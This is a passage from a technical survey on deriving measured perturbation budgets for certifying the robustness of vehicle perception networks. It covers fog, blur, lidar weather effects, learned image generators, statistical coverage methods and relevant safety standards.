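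They therefore rendered each view twice, once in clear weather and once in fog, and certified all blends between the two images. A blend only approximates thinner fog. If full fog has strengths of 0.26 at 20 m and 0.78 at 100 m, an even blend has 0.13 and 0.39. Real fog with a strength of 0.39 at 100 m would have only 0.09 at 20 m.

Ghalan and colleagues averaged the change in steering over the lap and divided it by the change that would use up the lane margin in 1.85 seconds. For a network trained only in clear weather, this ratio was 0.69 in full fog but 1.01 at 41% of full strength, so the network would have passed a check at full fog alone. The car did leave its lane in the simulator, which Ghalan and colleagues attribute to the intermediate strength. That explanation is doubtful because those laps took place in full fog, where the ratio was within the limit. The calculation is still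 a good reason to certify the whole range of fog densities, not only the thickest fog.

### Exposure, blur, rain and dirt

For the other effects, the developer can usually name a measurable quantity, but a certifier cannot always encode it exactly.

| Effect | Measurable quantity | Source of the range | Encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong exposure | Factor by which the image is too bright or too dark | Recordings at tunnel exits and in low sun | One parameter, linear except where values clip |
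| Blur | Width of a sharp edge, or length of a smear, in pixels | Lens tests, longest exposure, fastest turn | Blends of a sharp image and blurred ones |
| Rain in the air | Rainfall in millimetres per hour | Weather records for the area of operation | No exact set, because the streaks are random |
| Dirt on the lens | Position, size and opacity of each spot | Photographs from vehicles in service | One opacity parameter for each position |

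Exposure is the easiest of these effects to encode as a parameter range. If a camera leaving a tunnel lets in 1.41 times the correct amount of light, the tone curve multiplies every stored value by 1.17, so a value of 150 becomes 176. Published tests cover much smaller changes. *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2024) certifies a system that estimates an aircraft's position and orientation from overhead images, and shifts the brightness of those images by 1 or 2 levels.

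Paterson and colleagues tested their six sign classifiers against stronger contrast and blur, but encoded only haze for the verifier. Their most accurate network performed best over most of the haze range, but another did better when contrast changed.

Motion blur depends on the exposure time. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car turning at 20 degrees per second smears the image by 4.2 pixels during a 12-millisecond exposure. Blurring by a fixed amount is a weighted sum of neighbouring pixels, which a certifier handles easily, but the weights change with the width of the blur. Luo and colleagues avoid this problem by using a perturbation set that consists of all weighted averages of an original image and several altered versions, which they suggest for weather, motion blur and dust on the lens. However, averaging a sharp image of a sign with a smeared one produces a sharp sign with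 a faint smear around it, which does not look like a shorter smear. Adding images with intermediate smears brings the set closer to real blur.

A spot of dirt is simple to encode once its position is fixed, because its opacity can be the only parameter. But each position needs its own proof, and a spot 6 pixels wide has 625 possible positions on a 30 by 30 image. Water drops are harder to encode because they bend light and show a distorted copy of the scene.

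Falling rain has no fixed pattern that a single parameter could scale. Ghalan and colleagues excluded rain for this reason, since the CARLA simulator renders it with some randomness. A developer can still bound the failure probability by sampling, as with sensor noise, if they collect many rainy images that are representative of the rain in the operational design domain.

### Lidar in fog and rain

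Fog weakens a lidar pulse on the way to the target and again on the way back. With this loss added to the earlier rule for clear air, the echo strength is proportional to

reflectivity · exp(−2 · β · r) / r²

where r is the distance. An engineer can measure β at the laser's wavelength by comparing echoes from a fixed plate in clear air and in a fog chamber. If the echo from a plate 20 m away falls to 55% of its strength in clear air, β is −ln(0.55)/40, or 0.015 per metre.

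One of the lidars described earlier lost a plate with 10% reflectivity beyond 30 m in daylight. If that lidar needs the same echo strength in fog, and β is the same for the laser as for visible light, the formula gives these detection ranges (5% definition):

| Target | Clear air | Visibility 200 m | Visibility 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% reflectivity | 30 m | 22 m | 13 m |
| 80% reflectivity | 85 m | 44 m | 22 m |

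Fog with a visibility of 200 m halves this lidar's range for bright targets. At 100 m, a driver could still see a large dark object, but the lidar would detect neither bright nor dark targets.

Droplets also scatter some light back to the lidar. The nearest droplets produce the strongest echoes, so false points can appear a few metres in front of the device. The number of false points depends on the device's detection threshold and on whether it reports the first, strongest or last echo of each pulse, so the developer has to count them in fog tests of the actual device.

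Engineers can model attenuation in rain with a power law, β = a · Rᵇ, where R is the rainfall rate in millimetres per hour and a and b are fitted to measurements. The law describes only the average loss, but a single large drop close to the lidar can block one pulse or return a false echo while the neighbouring pulses get through.

Certificates such as PointGuard's can cover these scattered losses and false points, but not a dark car beyond the detection range. The developer has to exclude such conditions from the operational design domain or rely on another sensor.

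### Perturbation sets learned from images

When no formula describes an effect, a network can learn it from pairs of images that show the same scene with and without the effect. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, train a generator g that receives an original image x and a short list of numbers z, and produces an altered image. The perturbation set is

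{ g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε }

Here ε limits the length of z, a list of numbers. These numbers have no units, but Wong and Kolter choose ε from data. During training, a second network, the encoder, learns to assign a z to each pair of images. For CIFAR-10 photographs with 12 kinds of artificial damage, including fog and blur, they set ε to 2.7, 3.9 and 10.2, the lengths below which 25%, 50% and 75% of the assigned z's fall.

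This comes close to a measured perturbation budget with a stated coverage, but the percentages are for a dataset of computer-generated fog and blur, not for weather on real roads. Wong and Kolter also learned a perturbation set from real photographs of a thousand scenes, each under 25 kinds of lighting. A carmaker could do something similar with a fixed roadside camera that photographs the same signs all year. Pairs of photographs from separate drives work less well because the viewpoint and traffic change along with the weather, which is why Ghalan and colleagues rejected such a collection.

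A developer can certify a classifier over a learned set by adding random noise to z and applying randomized smoothing, as Wong and Kolter do. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (Wu, Tagomori and colleagues, 2022) instead obtains a deterministic proof by joining the generator and the classifier into one network whose input is z. Image generators often end in an S-shaped function, which verifiers bound only loosely, so the paper's verifier starts with loose bounds and tightens them wherever a supposed counterexample turns out to be impossible. Engineers can inspect the image from a real counterexample to see whether the classifier made a mistake or the generator produced an unrealistic image.

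As in the competition benchmark with a generated vehicle, the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it matters how close these are to real photographs. Wong and Kolter measure this by searching the set for the image nearest to each altered test image. The average error was 0.005 for the artificial damage and 0.006 for real lighting. If these are mean squared errors on a scale from 0 to 1, 0.005 corresponds to a typical error of 18 levels per value, or an L2 distance of about 3.9 for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values. A certificate would need an additional L2 radius of that size around every generated image to include the real one, but randomized smoothing with σ = 1.00 and the sampling used by Cohen and colleagues can certify at most 3.8.

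### Image generators as sensor models

A generator can also replace the camera and draw the image from the vehicle's position. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) does this for a network that steers an aircraft along a runway. The generator receives the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers for other variation, such as the visibility of the centreline, and draws a grey image of 8 by 16 pixels. A verifier calculates the possible steering commands for each of 16,384 small ranges of position and heading, and from these the positions the aircraft can reach next. Katz and colleagues proved that, for the images the generator can draw, the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it if the initial heading error is reasonably small.

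The two extra numbers originally ranged from −1 to 1. Katz and colleagues narrowed the range to ±0.8 because the generator produced flawed images near the ends. This is sensible for image quality, but the limits do not correspond to any range of light or weather.

To measure the gap, they used a verifier to find the generated image nearest to each of the 10,000 training images. They report the share of training images that have a generated image within any given L2 distance. A distance of 1 equals one pixel changing from black to white, or all 128 pixels changing by about 23 levels each. The comparison shows what the generator fails to draw, such as the large parts of the centreline that one version missed. The training images came from a flight simulator, so the measurement does not cover the gap between the simulator and a real runway.

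In *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, Parameshwaran and Wang (2025) train a generator on images from a driving simulator, including copies with changed brightness and motion blur. They sort the generator's inputs into regions by steering command and verify the steering network over each region. Their training minimises the mean squared difference between original and reconstructed images, which keeps the average difference small but does not limit the difference for any single image.

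*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) uses a generator whose inputs have a physical meaning. In its example, a car has to brake for a stationary obstacle, and the generator produces a 32 by 32 pixel colour image from the distance to the obstacle and the altitude of the sun, which ranges from 0 to 90 degrees. A developer can therefore take the range from the operational design domain. If the car drives only when the sun is at least 10 degrees above the horizon, the range is 10 to 90 degrees. The proof also covers cases where the sun's altitude changes from one image to the next, which is stricter than necessary.

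Akinwande and colleagues divided the starting distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s into 10,000 cells. They proved that the car stops in time in 4,677 cells and found collisions in 3,498. Almost all the others were still to be analyzed. Most of the collisions would happen with any controller, because full braking slows the car by 7.93 m/s², which is too little to stop it in time in about 3,150 cells.

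Akinwande and colleagues measured their generator's error on 2,487 simulator images held out of training. The root mean square error was 0.118, or 30 levels on the 0–255 pixel scale, compared with 0.191 for an older generator with 130 times as many parameters. Structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images, rose from 0.489 to 0.823. An error of 30 levels is still large compared with the radii that verifiers usually handle. They acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects the generator to the camera, and they propose training on real images as a next step.

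Pixel differences are also an incomplete measure, as the steering network's reaction to the two kinds of fog showed. Katz et al. and Akinwande et al. therefore also compare the estimates that the network under test makes from generated images with those it makes from simulator images. This compares the output that matters for safety, but the developer has to repeat it whenever the network changes.

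The gap is easier to measure for a sign in fog than for a whole scene. An engineer can mount a camera and a visibility sensor at the roadside, photograph the sign in clear air and in many fogs, and fit β and the airlight to each foggy photograph. The fitted β should agree with the sensor's reading. If the largest remaining difference at any pixel is 6 levels, the certificate must cover an L-infinity radius of at least 6/255 around every image the formula produces, plus a margin for fogs the camera did not record.

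## Combining the sources and stating how much they cover

A photograph of a sign taken through fog also contains sensor noise, and the camera may be mounted slightly crooked. Even if a developer has a valid certificate for each of these effects separately, the certificates may not cover a photograph that combines them.

### Why separate certificates do not add up

Suppose a linear classifier scores the correct class 1 point above the next-highest class. Fog within its permitted range lowers this lead by at most 0.6, and so does a crooked mounting. Either effect alone leaves a lead of at least 0.4, so a verifier certifies the classifier against each separately. If both occur at full strength, the lead becomes 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, and the classifier chooses the wrong class.

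When one effect follows another, the total L2 change to the image is at most the sum of the two changes. If the certified L2 radius is 2.0, the first effect moves the image by at most 0.8, and the second moves the result by at most 0.9, the total is at most 1.7 and the certificate holds. But fog and camera rotation usually move an image much further than any certified radius. The verifier then needs a joint perturbation set, which contains every image that a permitted combination of effects can produce.

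*A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) points out that relatively few researchers study such combinations. It also criticises earlier work by Tramèr and Boneh for making the effects share one budget, so that an attacker who uses half of one has only half of the other left. In the example above, every such mixture lowers the lead by 0.6, and the classifier would pass. But fog doesn't limit how far a bracket can bend, so a developer has to allow for both in full.

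Joint certificates are harder to obtain. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) certifies a classifier that receives an image and a text. When one text token was allowed to change, certified accuracy fell much faster as the image radius grew. Part of this effect is specific to language, where one word can reverse the meaning, so the experiment does not predict how much certified accuracy would fall if a certificate for fog also had to cover sensor noise.

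### The order in which effects occur

Light passes through the effects in a fixed order, and the joint set has to follow it:

image = processing(noise(lens(atmosphere(geometry(scene)))))

| Stage | What varies | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry | Camera pose | Which part of the scene each pixel sees |
| Atmosphere | Fog density, rain | How much of the scene's light arrives, and how much stray light joins it |
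| Lens | Blur, dirt | How the light spreads over the sensor |
| Sensor | Shot noise, dark noise | How many electrons each pixel counts |
| Image processing | Tone curve, denoising | Which values the network receives |

Swapping two stages can cause large errors. On the example sensor, a black digit at 1% of full scale gives a signal of 100 electrons with noise of 10.4. Fog of strength 0.5, with airlight at full scale, raises the signal to 5,050 electrons and the noise to 71. If a developer adds noise to the clear picture before applying the fog formula, the formula halves that noise to 5.2 electrons, about a fourteenth of the correct value.

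In the correct order, the digit's noise after the tone curve is 1.5 levels in clear air and 1.2 in fog. With the background from the earlier fog example, fog reduces the contrast from 171 levels to 43. A limit of 6.9 standard deviations therefore grows from 6% of the contrast to 19%, although the noise is slightly smaller.

The order in which changes are applied to an image can also affect whether an attack succeeds. *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (2022) shows this with a photograph of a warplane and a network trained for L-infinity robustness. The network classifies the photograph correctly under one order of attacks, but misclassifies it when the L-infinity change comes after changes of hue, saturation and rotation.

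A verifier can apply the sources in their physical order by dividing the parameter range into small cells. For each cell, such as yaw from 0.10 to 0.12 degrees and visibility from 200 to 210 m, it calculates the lowest and highest light level at each pixel. It then widens these limits by k standard deviations of the noise at the highest level and applies the tone curve to both ends. The starting picture should be an average of many photographs taken in clear air.

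### Adding worst cases or adding variances

Several errors can also affect the same quantity. A camera's yaw error may come from the factory calibration, the bracket, the windscreen and heat. The cautious approach adds the largest possible error from each source. JCGM (2008), a joint committee of metrology organisations, instead adds variances in its *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*:

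u² = Σ (cᵢ · uᵢ)²

Here uᵢ is the standard deviation of source i, and cᵢ is the change in the result per unit of change in that source. The range to state is ±ku, where k is a coverage factor. If the engineer knows only that an error lies within ±a, the guide's rule is to assume that every value in that interval is equally likely, which gives a variance of a²/3.

With twelve independent sources of ±0.05 degrees each, the worst cases add up to ±0.6 degrees. Adding the variances instead gives a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees, or a range of ±0.3 degrees with k = 3. With only three such sources, both methods give ±0.15 degrees. At k = 4.9, which a Gaussian error exceeds in one case in a million, adding variances gives a smaller range only when there are at least nine sources. A developer with a short list of bounded errors should therefore add the worst cases.

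Adding variances also requires independent errors. JCGM gives the example of ten 1,000-ohm resistors in series, all calibrated against the same standard with an uncertainty of 0.1 ohms. If the standard is wrong, all ten are wrong in the same direction, so the correct uncertainty of the total is 1 ohm. Treating the errors as independent gives 0.32 ohms. For two sources with correlation r, the term 2r · c₁u₁ · c₂u₂ must be added to the variance.

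Heat can increase a sensor's noise, by raising its dark current, and also tilt its bracket. Suppose strong noise and a large tilt each occur during 1% of driving time. If they were independent, they would coincide 0.01% of the time, and a developer might leave the combination out of the perturbation set. If both occur during the hottest 1% of driving time, they coincide a hundred times as often.

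The JCGM guide recommends treating the common influence as a separate input. The developer adds temperature as a parameter and calculates both the noise and the range of tilt from it. The cell for 60 to 65 °C then combines the larger noise with the larger tilt range, and the cell for 0 to 5 °C combines the smaller values. The guide also warns against counting an effect twice. For example, if the camera warmed up while the engineer photographed the test scene, the measured variance already includes some of the drift.

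The variance formula assumes that the result changes almost linearly with each input. This is reasonable for a yaw angle but not for a network's scores, which can change abruptly. Adding variances can therefore set the range of a physical quantity, but the verifier still has to check the whole range.

### How many measurements a claim needs

Engineers often take the largest error they have measured as the limit. If the samples are independent, the chance that all N of them lie within the smallest 95% of errors is 0.95ᴺ. For N = 59 this is 4.8%, so the largest of 59 samples bounds at least 95% of cases with 95% confidence. In general, to cover a share α with confidence β, the engineer needs

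N ≥ ln(1 − β) / ln α

| Share of cases covered, with 95% confidence | Independent samples |
|---|---|
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 99.9999% | About 3 million |

This method, known as Wilks' method, requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it often gives a limit that is too large. *Non-parametric Statistical Safety Analysis Tools to Support ATR Conversion to LEU* (Hallee, 2019) tested it for the safety analysis of a research reactor by drawing 10,000 sets of samples from a normal distribution. The largest of 59 samples exceeded the true 95th percentile by 41% on average. Taking the fifth largest of 181 samples gives the same guarantee and reduced the average excess to 19%. More measurements can therefore shrink a budget without weakening the claim, and a smaller budget is easier to certify.

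### Pixels, frames, cameras, temperatures and years

Fifty-nine frames from one camera are not 59 samples of cameras. The engineer has to count samples separately for each thing that varies.

| What varies | One independent sample | What the samples describe |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | One pixel in a pair of frames | This camera's noise at one brightness and temperature |
| Frames | One photograph of an unchanged scene | This camera's outliers and row noise |
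| Cameras | One production unit | Other units from the same production |
| Temperatures | One stable setting | The span between the tested settings |
| Years | One camera after long use | Cameras of that age and history |

By EMVA's formula, a pair of megapixel images is enough to estimate one camera's noise variance to about 0.14%, but it doesn't show how other cameras differ. Collecting three million frames at 30 frames per second takes only 28 hours, and that many frames can support a claim of one frame in a million if the noise is independent from frame to frame.

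The main constraint is the number of cameras measured. In a fleet of 100,000 cars, a limit that covers 95% of units may leave 5,000 cars outside it. Reducing that to 100 requires measuring 2,995 cameras. An engineer who has only ten can assume instead that noise levels are normally distributed across units. The limit for 99.9% of units with 95% confidence is then the average plus 5.2 sample standard deviations. If the ten cameras average 1.25 levels of noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, the limit is 1.51 levels. However, a bad batch of sensors would not follow the normal distribution, and a sample of ten may not include any of them.

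A manufacturer can avoid the problem by measuring every camera before it leaves the factory and rejecting units above the limit. Two images per brightness level are enough to measure the noise. The engineer can also avoid random sampling for temperature by testing the extremes and several settings between them. Ageing is the hardest to measure. Heating a camera for weeks can imitate years of use, but only for faults that heat accelerates, so developers also need cameras from old cars.

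### Setting a limit with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets a similar limit with fewer samples but gives a weaker guarantee. The engineer scores each of n recordings, giving larger disturbances larger scores, and sorts the scores from smallest to largest. The limit is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. If the next recording is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, its score stays within the limit with probability at least 1 − α. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026) describes this procedure as choosing a safety margin from held-out errors.

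To cover 95% of cases, 19 recordings are enough, and the limit is the largest of them. The 95% is an average over all the sets of 19 recordings the engineer might have collected. Any particular set has a 38% chance (0.95¹⁹) of giving a limit that covers less than 95% of cases. If the engineer collects 59 recordings and still takes the largest as the limit, this chance falls to 5%, which is Wilks' result. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) explains how the two guarantees are related. A developer who sets the budget once and then builds thousands of cars should use the second guarantee, which has a stated confidence.

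The method suits joint budgets because one score can combine several effects. For each recording, the engineer divides the yaw error, the fog density and the largest pixel deviation by their planned limits and takes the largest of the three ratios as the score. If the conformal limit is 1.2, enlarging all three ranges by 20% gives the stated joint coverage. The effects can depend on each other in any way, because the recordings contain that dependence. However, the engineer needs recordings in which all three quantities are known.

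The recordings and the next case must be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probabilities. Summer recordings are not exchangeable with a winter drive. Pooled readings from a few cameras are also not exchangeable with a reading from a new camera, because readings from the same camera resemble each other.

Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, solve the second problem for data that come in groups. Their method gives each group the same total weight, regardless of how many readings it contains, and reserves an equal weight for the unseen group, whose reading might be arbitrarily large. With K cameras, the reserved weight is 1/(K + 1). The limit is finite only if this weight does not exceed the permitted failure rate, so a finite 95% limit needs at least 19 cameras and a finite 99.9% limit needs at least 999,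 however many frames each camera records.

A few readings from the new camera can reduce the number of reference cameras needed for a finite 95% limit. Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction*, use such readings partly to adapt the scores to the new camera and partly for calibration. If each reference camera has 100 readings and the new one has 50, their formula gives a finite 95% limit with 14 reference cameras instead of 19. They tested the method on simulations and census income data, not on sensors.

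### Bounding the network's error directly

A developer can also skip the perturbation set and apply conformal prediction to the network's output. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) argues that physical sensor models miss effects such as lidar reflections, and that nobody knows how well learned image generators match reality. It therefore treats the network's estimate as the true value plus an error and uses recorded runs to bound the error.

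The error often depends on where the vehicle is, so one method divides the vehicle's possible states into regions. It records the largest error in each region for every run, and conformal prediction turns these values into one limit per region. The regions' permitted failure probabilities add up to 5%. A verification program then calculates every state the vehicle can reach if the errors stay within their limits.

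*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) extended the method and tested it on two systems. In the first, a network locates a car on a hill from blurred images. With seven regions, the limits held in 95.2% of 2,000 new runs, and verification took 256 hours. The second is a model of a one-tenth-scale racing car with lidar. The limits held in 97.5% of new runs, and the program proved that the car stays about 21 cm from the walls when they hold.

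These guarantees cover the behaviour of the whole vehicle, which an input certificate does not. They also account for every disturbance in the recordings, even those nobody has modelled. But a racing run lasts only five seconds, and the method permits failure in one run in twenty. Stricter guarantees need far more runs, each with a known true position.

The results also apply only to the network and controller that produced the runs, so the developer has to calibrate again after retraining the network. A different controller would steer the car into different situations, and the old runs would no longer be exchangeable with new ones. An input budget describes the sensor and its surroundings, so it remains valid for the next network as long as the camera and its processing stay the same.

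An input budget is therefore the better choice for noise, mounting errors and uniform fog, which engineers can measure and model. Output errors are better for falling rain or lidar reflections, where a model would be guesswork. They are also a useful check on the budget, because if a network often fails in recordings that its certificates should cover, either the budget omits a disturbance or the images were unlike those the developer certified.

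### Testing a finished budget

The engineer should test a budget on recordings that were not used to set it. The engineer mounts signs in front of several cameras that were not used for calibration, including some from old cars, and photographs each unchanged scene repeatedly at different temperatures and light levels. The average of 100 photographs is the reference for noise. The engineer fits the fog and camera-pose parameters to each photograph, then checks that they lie within their ranges and that the remaining difference at every pixel is within that pixel's noise limit.

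The engineer then counts the recordings that fall outside the set. For a claim of 99.9% coverage, 2,995 independent recordings with none outside confirm the claim with 95% confidence. A test that allows one outside needs about 4,740 recordings, and the engineer has to choose this number in advance, because adding recordings until the result looks good would invalidate the stated confidence. If the claim is about the share of cameras covered, the test needs that many cameras. Testing five cameras can show that the budget is too small, but it can't confirm 99.9% coverage.

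The pattern of failures also helps to identify their cause. A single pixel far outside its limit suggests a defect, while a whole row outside its limits suggests correlated noise. If the engineer enlarges the budget in response to a failure, the old test recordings have become calibration data, and the next test needs new ones. If no recording comes near the limits, the budget is probably larger than necessary.

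### When the certifier cannot reach the budget

The tested budget may still be too large for any verifier to prove robustness within it. A budget shrunk to fit the verifier would no longer be based on the measurements, but the developer has other options.

Narrowing the operating conditions removes the hardest cases. For example, the developer might permit fog by day but not at night, as long as the car can reliably recognise the excluded conditions.

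Splitting the range gives the verifier smaller problems with tighter bounds, but the number of problems grows quickly. Ten steps each for yaw, pitch, roll and fog density make 10,000 proofs per image. Durand and colleagues' road-sign problems took 89 minutes each on average, and at that rate 10,000 proofs would take 1.7 years on one computer. Splitting is impractical for noise, which has a separate value for every pixel and colour, and it cannot help where the network really fails.

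A better sensor reduces the budget. If each pixel can hold four times as many electrons and collects four times as much light, shot noise halves relative to full scale, and the radius for a 224 by 224 image falls from 8.6/255 to about 4.3/255. Larger pixels or a wider lens opening may be preferable to a longer exposure for collecting the extra light, because a longer exposure would increase motion blur. A stiffer bracket also reduces the budget by narrowing the range of camera angles.

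If none of this is enough, the developer can use statistical evidence. A program draws temperature, pose, visibility and noise from their measured joint distribution, generates the image and runs the network. If about three million draws produce no errors, the failure probability for that distribution is below one in a million, with 95% confidence. At one millisecond per draw, this takes 50 minutes. But if the distribution was measured on ten cameras, no number of draws can account for how unmeasured cameras differ from those ten.

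## What a safety argument lacks when the radius has no measured basis

Suppose a developer skips the measurements and takes a radius of 2/255 from the literature. A verifier then certifies a sign classifier at this radius on 92% of the test images (an invented figure). The safety argument reads as follows:

- Evidence: on 92% of the test images, the class stays the same under every change of up to 2 levels per colour value.
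- Claim: the classifier tolerates sensor noise in its operational design domain.

The safety argument needs six premises to connect evidence about one network and a list of images to a claim that also covers cameras, roads and years of use.

| Premise | Does a measured budget supply it? |
|---|---|
| Real disturbances lie inside the perturbation set | Yes |
| The argument states the coverage | Yes |
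| The test images represent the images the car will record | No |
| The certified outputs are correct | No |
| The developer has dealt with the other 8% of images | No, but the measured noise allows further tests |
| The budget still holds as sensors age | Only for the ages the engineer measured |

### Disturbances outside the set

For the example sensor, the first premise in the table is false. In mid-grey areas, its noise has a standard deviation of 1.25 levels, so about 11% of the values deviate by more than 2 levels. In a road-sign image with 2,700 values, that is about 300 values per frame, before rounding to whole levels. If the errors are independent, the chance that every value stays within 2 levels is about 10⁻¹³⁶. The certificates apply to practically none of the frames this camera records.

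The classifier may still read all these frames correctly, because random noise rarely produces the changes that cause errors, but the certificates are no evidence that it does. With a quieter camera, at 0.32 levels of noise, the same certificates would cover all but one frame in a million. A reviewer who sees only "92% at 2/255" cannot tell which of the two cameras the system uses.

Stating the coverage also gives the reviewer an upper limit on the failure rate. If noise pushes at most one frame in a million outside the set around a certified image, it changes the output in at most one frame in a million, even if the network fails on every frame outside the set. Without a coverage figure, the reviewer has no limit to compare with the failure rate that the vehicle can tolerate.

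### Unrepresentative images and wrong answers

The 92% is an average over the test collection, and the car may encounter a different mix of conditions. Suppose the collection has 900 daytime images and 100 night images, and the verifier certifies 99% of the daytime images and 29% of the night ones. The average is 92%. For a car that does half its driving at night, the figure would be 64%.

Under a draft standard on formal methods for neural networks (ISO/IEC, 2022), a stability criterion establishes whether a property holds throughout a domain, not just on a set of examples such as a validation dataset, so a count of test images does not qualify.

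Engineers often have to rely on example inputs anyway. *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2023) aimed to verify properties of a maintenance network over all its inputs. To make verification feasible, the team instead checked the properties around the points in the test dataset. They left it to future work to show that this substitution is adequate and to bound its error.

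The developer can at least look for gaps in the collection. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) suggests a method in its concept paper on machine learning. The developer divides the range of each operating parameter into steps and counts the data points in each combination of steps, or cell. With five steps of visibility, six of light level and four of distance, a collection of sign images has 120 cells. If a cell is empty, the 92% gives no information about those conditions. Noise measurements show which cells are likely to be hardest, but the developer still has to collect the images.

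Measuring noise also cannot show whether a stable prediction is correct. If the model misclassifies 30 of 920 certified images, only the other 890 support the safety claim.

### The images without a certificate

For the other 8% of images, the verifier either found a counterexample or reached no result. The network may still handle sensor noise well on most of these images. The developer can check this by sampling the measured noise.

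A narrower proof may also be enough for a safety argument. Grese and Pasareanu describe targeted robustness, which means that one particular wrong class cannot occur within the radius. For example, a car that reads a 30 km/h sign as 80 km/h may drive far too fast through a residential street. A verifier may be able to rule out this error on an image even if it cannot rule out all 42 wrong classes.

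The developer can't assume that the next frame will correct a mistake, because successive frames of the same sign look alike. If one lacks a certificate, the next probably does too. Three in a row will therefore probably lack one more often than the 0.05% of cases expected if each frame independently had an 8% chance of lacking one.

### Ageing sensors

A small increase in noise can greatly reduce coverage. Suppose the developer certifies the sign images at 8/255, slightly more than the 7.8/255 that the example sensor needs around a noise-free image. When the camera is new, about one frame in 2.4 million leaves the set, or one every 22 hours at 30 frames per second. If the noise grows by 20%, the rate rises to about one frame in 3,800, or one every two minutes.

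The developer can add a margin based on measurements of old cameras, or have workshops repeat the noise measurement during inspections.

*Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) includes this kind of follow-up in its requirements for safety arguments for automated vehicles. The argument must cover the system's whole life and address how well its assumptions continue to hold on the road. The paper also distinguishes a risk argument, which traces how the developer reduces each hazard, from a confidence argument, which gives reasons to trust the steps of the risk argument. In the sign example, the certificates are part of the risk argument, and the noise measurements are part of a confidence argument that supports applying those certificates to the road. If the radius comes from a benchmark, nothing supports that step.

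### Harm from a radius that is too small or too large

If the radius is too small, a high certified share is weak evidence that the system tolerates the camera's noise. The share never falls as the radius shrinks, so a developer who needs a high number has a reason to choose a small radius. Setting the radius from measurements before running the verifier removes this temptation.

If the radius is too large, the developer may reject the better network. Suppose a camera needs a radius of 2/255 and the developer can choose between two classifiers (the figures are invented):

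| | Correct on unaltered images | Correct and certified at 2/255 | Correct and certified at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 98% | 93% | 30% |
| Network B | 92% | 88% | 70% |

A developer who insists on 8/255 will choose network B. That network misreads 8 signs in 100 without any noise, compared with 2 in 100 for network A, and it has fewer certificates at the radius the camera needs. These figures are invented, but training for a larger radius usually does lower accuracy on unaltered images.

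Too large a radius can also lead the developer to exclude night driving needlessly or to buy a quieter sensor than the car needs. But the developer at least sees the failed check and can ask whether the requirement was reasonable. If the radius is too small, the check passes, and nobody has an obvious reason to question the result.

### What standards and guidance ask for

ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) is the published standard that deals most directly with certificates. It requires developers to describe the network's domain by clearly defined attributes and recommends bounding those attributes in the robustness specification. To prove that a network still performs well with noisy inputs, developers must express a stability property. The clauses on domains and stability do not explain how to derive the bounds from a sensor. One example is a certificate for all rotations of an image within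 5 degrees, with no reason given for the 5 degrees.

ISO/IEC acknowledge that meaningful input values are hard to define when individual inputs, such as pixels, have no meaning of their own. Measured noise limits and physical parameters such as visibility avoid much of this difficulty.

EASA's concept paper comes closer to asking for a measured budget. Applicants have to verify that the trained network is stable under the disturbances they anticipate in operation, and EASA gives sensor noise as an example. They have to do this across the whole operational design domain, including its edges, and then repeat it for the version of the network that runs in the aircraft. Snow and fog fall under a separate objective for robustness in adverse conditions. EASA considers formal methods promising for that objective, but apparently still limited to local evaluations.

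EASA also expects applicants to specify the accuracy and resolution of the data for each operating parameter, and to have experts review the parameter ranges and how the parameters depend on each other. An applicant could meet these objectives with the measurements described in the earlier sections. However, the objectives do not include a formula for turning sensor accuracy into a perturbation range, so experts could approve a range that is only a plausible guess.

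AMLAS, a method from the University of York, guides developers from top-level safety goals to the evidence they need at each stage of machine learning. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) calls it generic because it does not presuppose particular weaknesses of AI. York's guidance on verification, by Grese and Pasareanu, lets the user specify the perturbation radius but does not discuss how to derive it from sensor noise.

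For road vehicles, ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as low sun blinding a camera, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI. Citing ISO/PAS 8800, Loba and colleagues argue that developers of automated vehicles can no longer just collect evidence and must show how each piece of work helps to remove unreasonable risk. A certificate with an unexplained radius would not meet this expectation, because nobody can say which risk it reduces.

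UL 4600 contains criteria for judging whether an autonomous system's safety case is acceptable. According to Loba and colleagues, it provides no process or requirements for constructing the argument. An assessor could use these criteria to question a radius, but the developer would still have to work out the right one.

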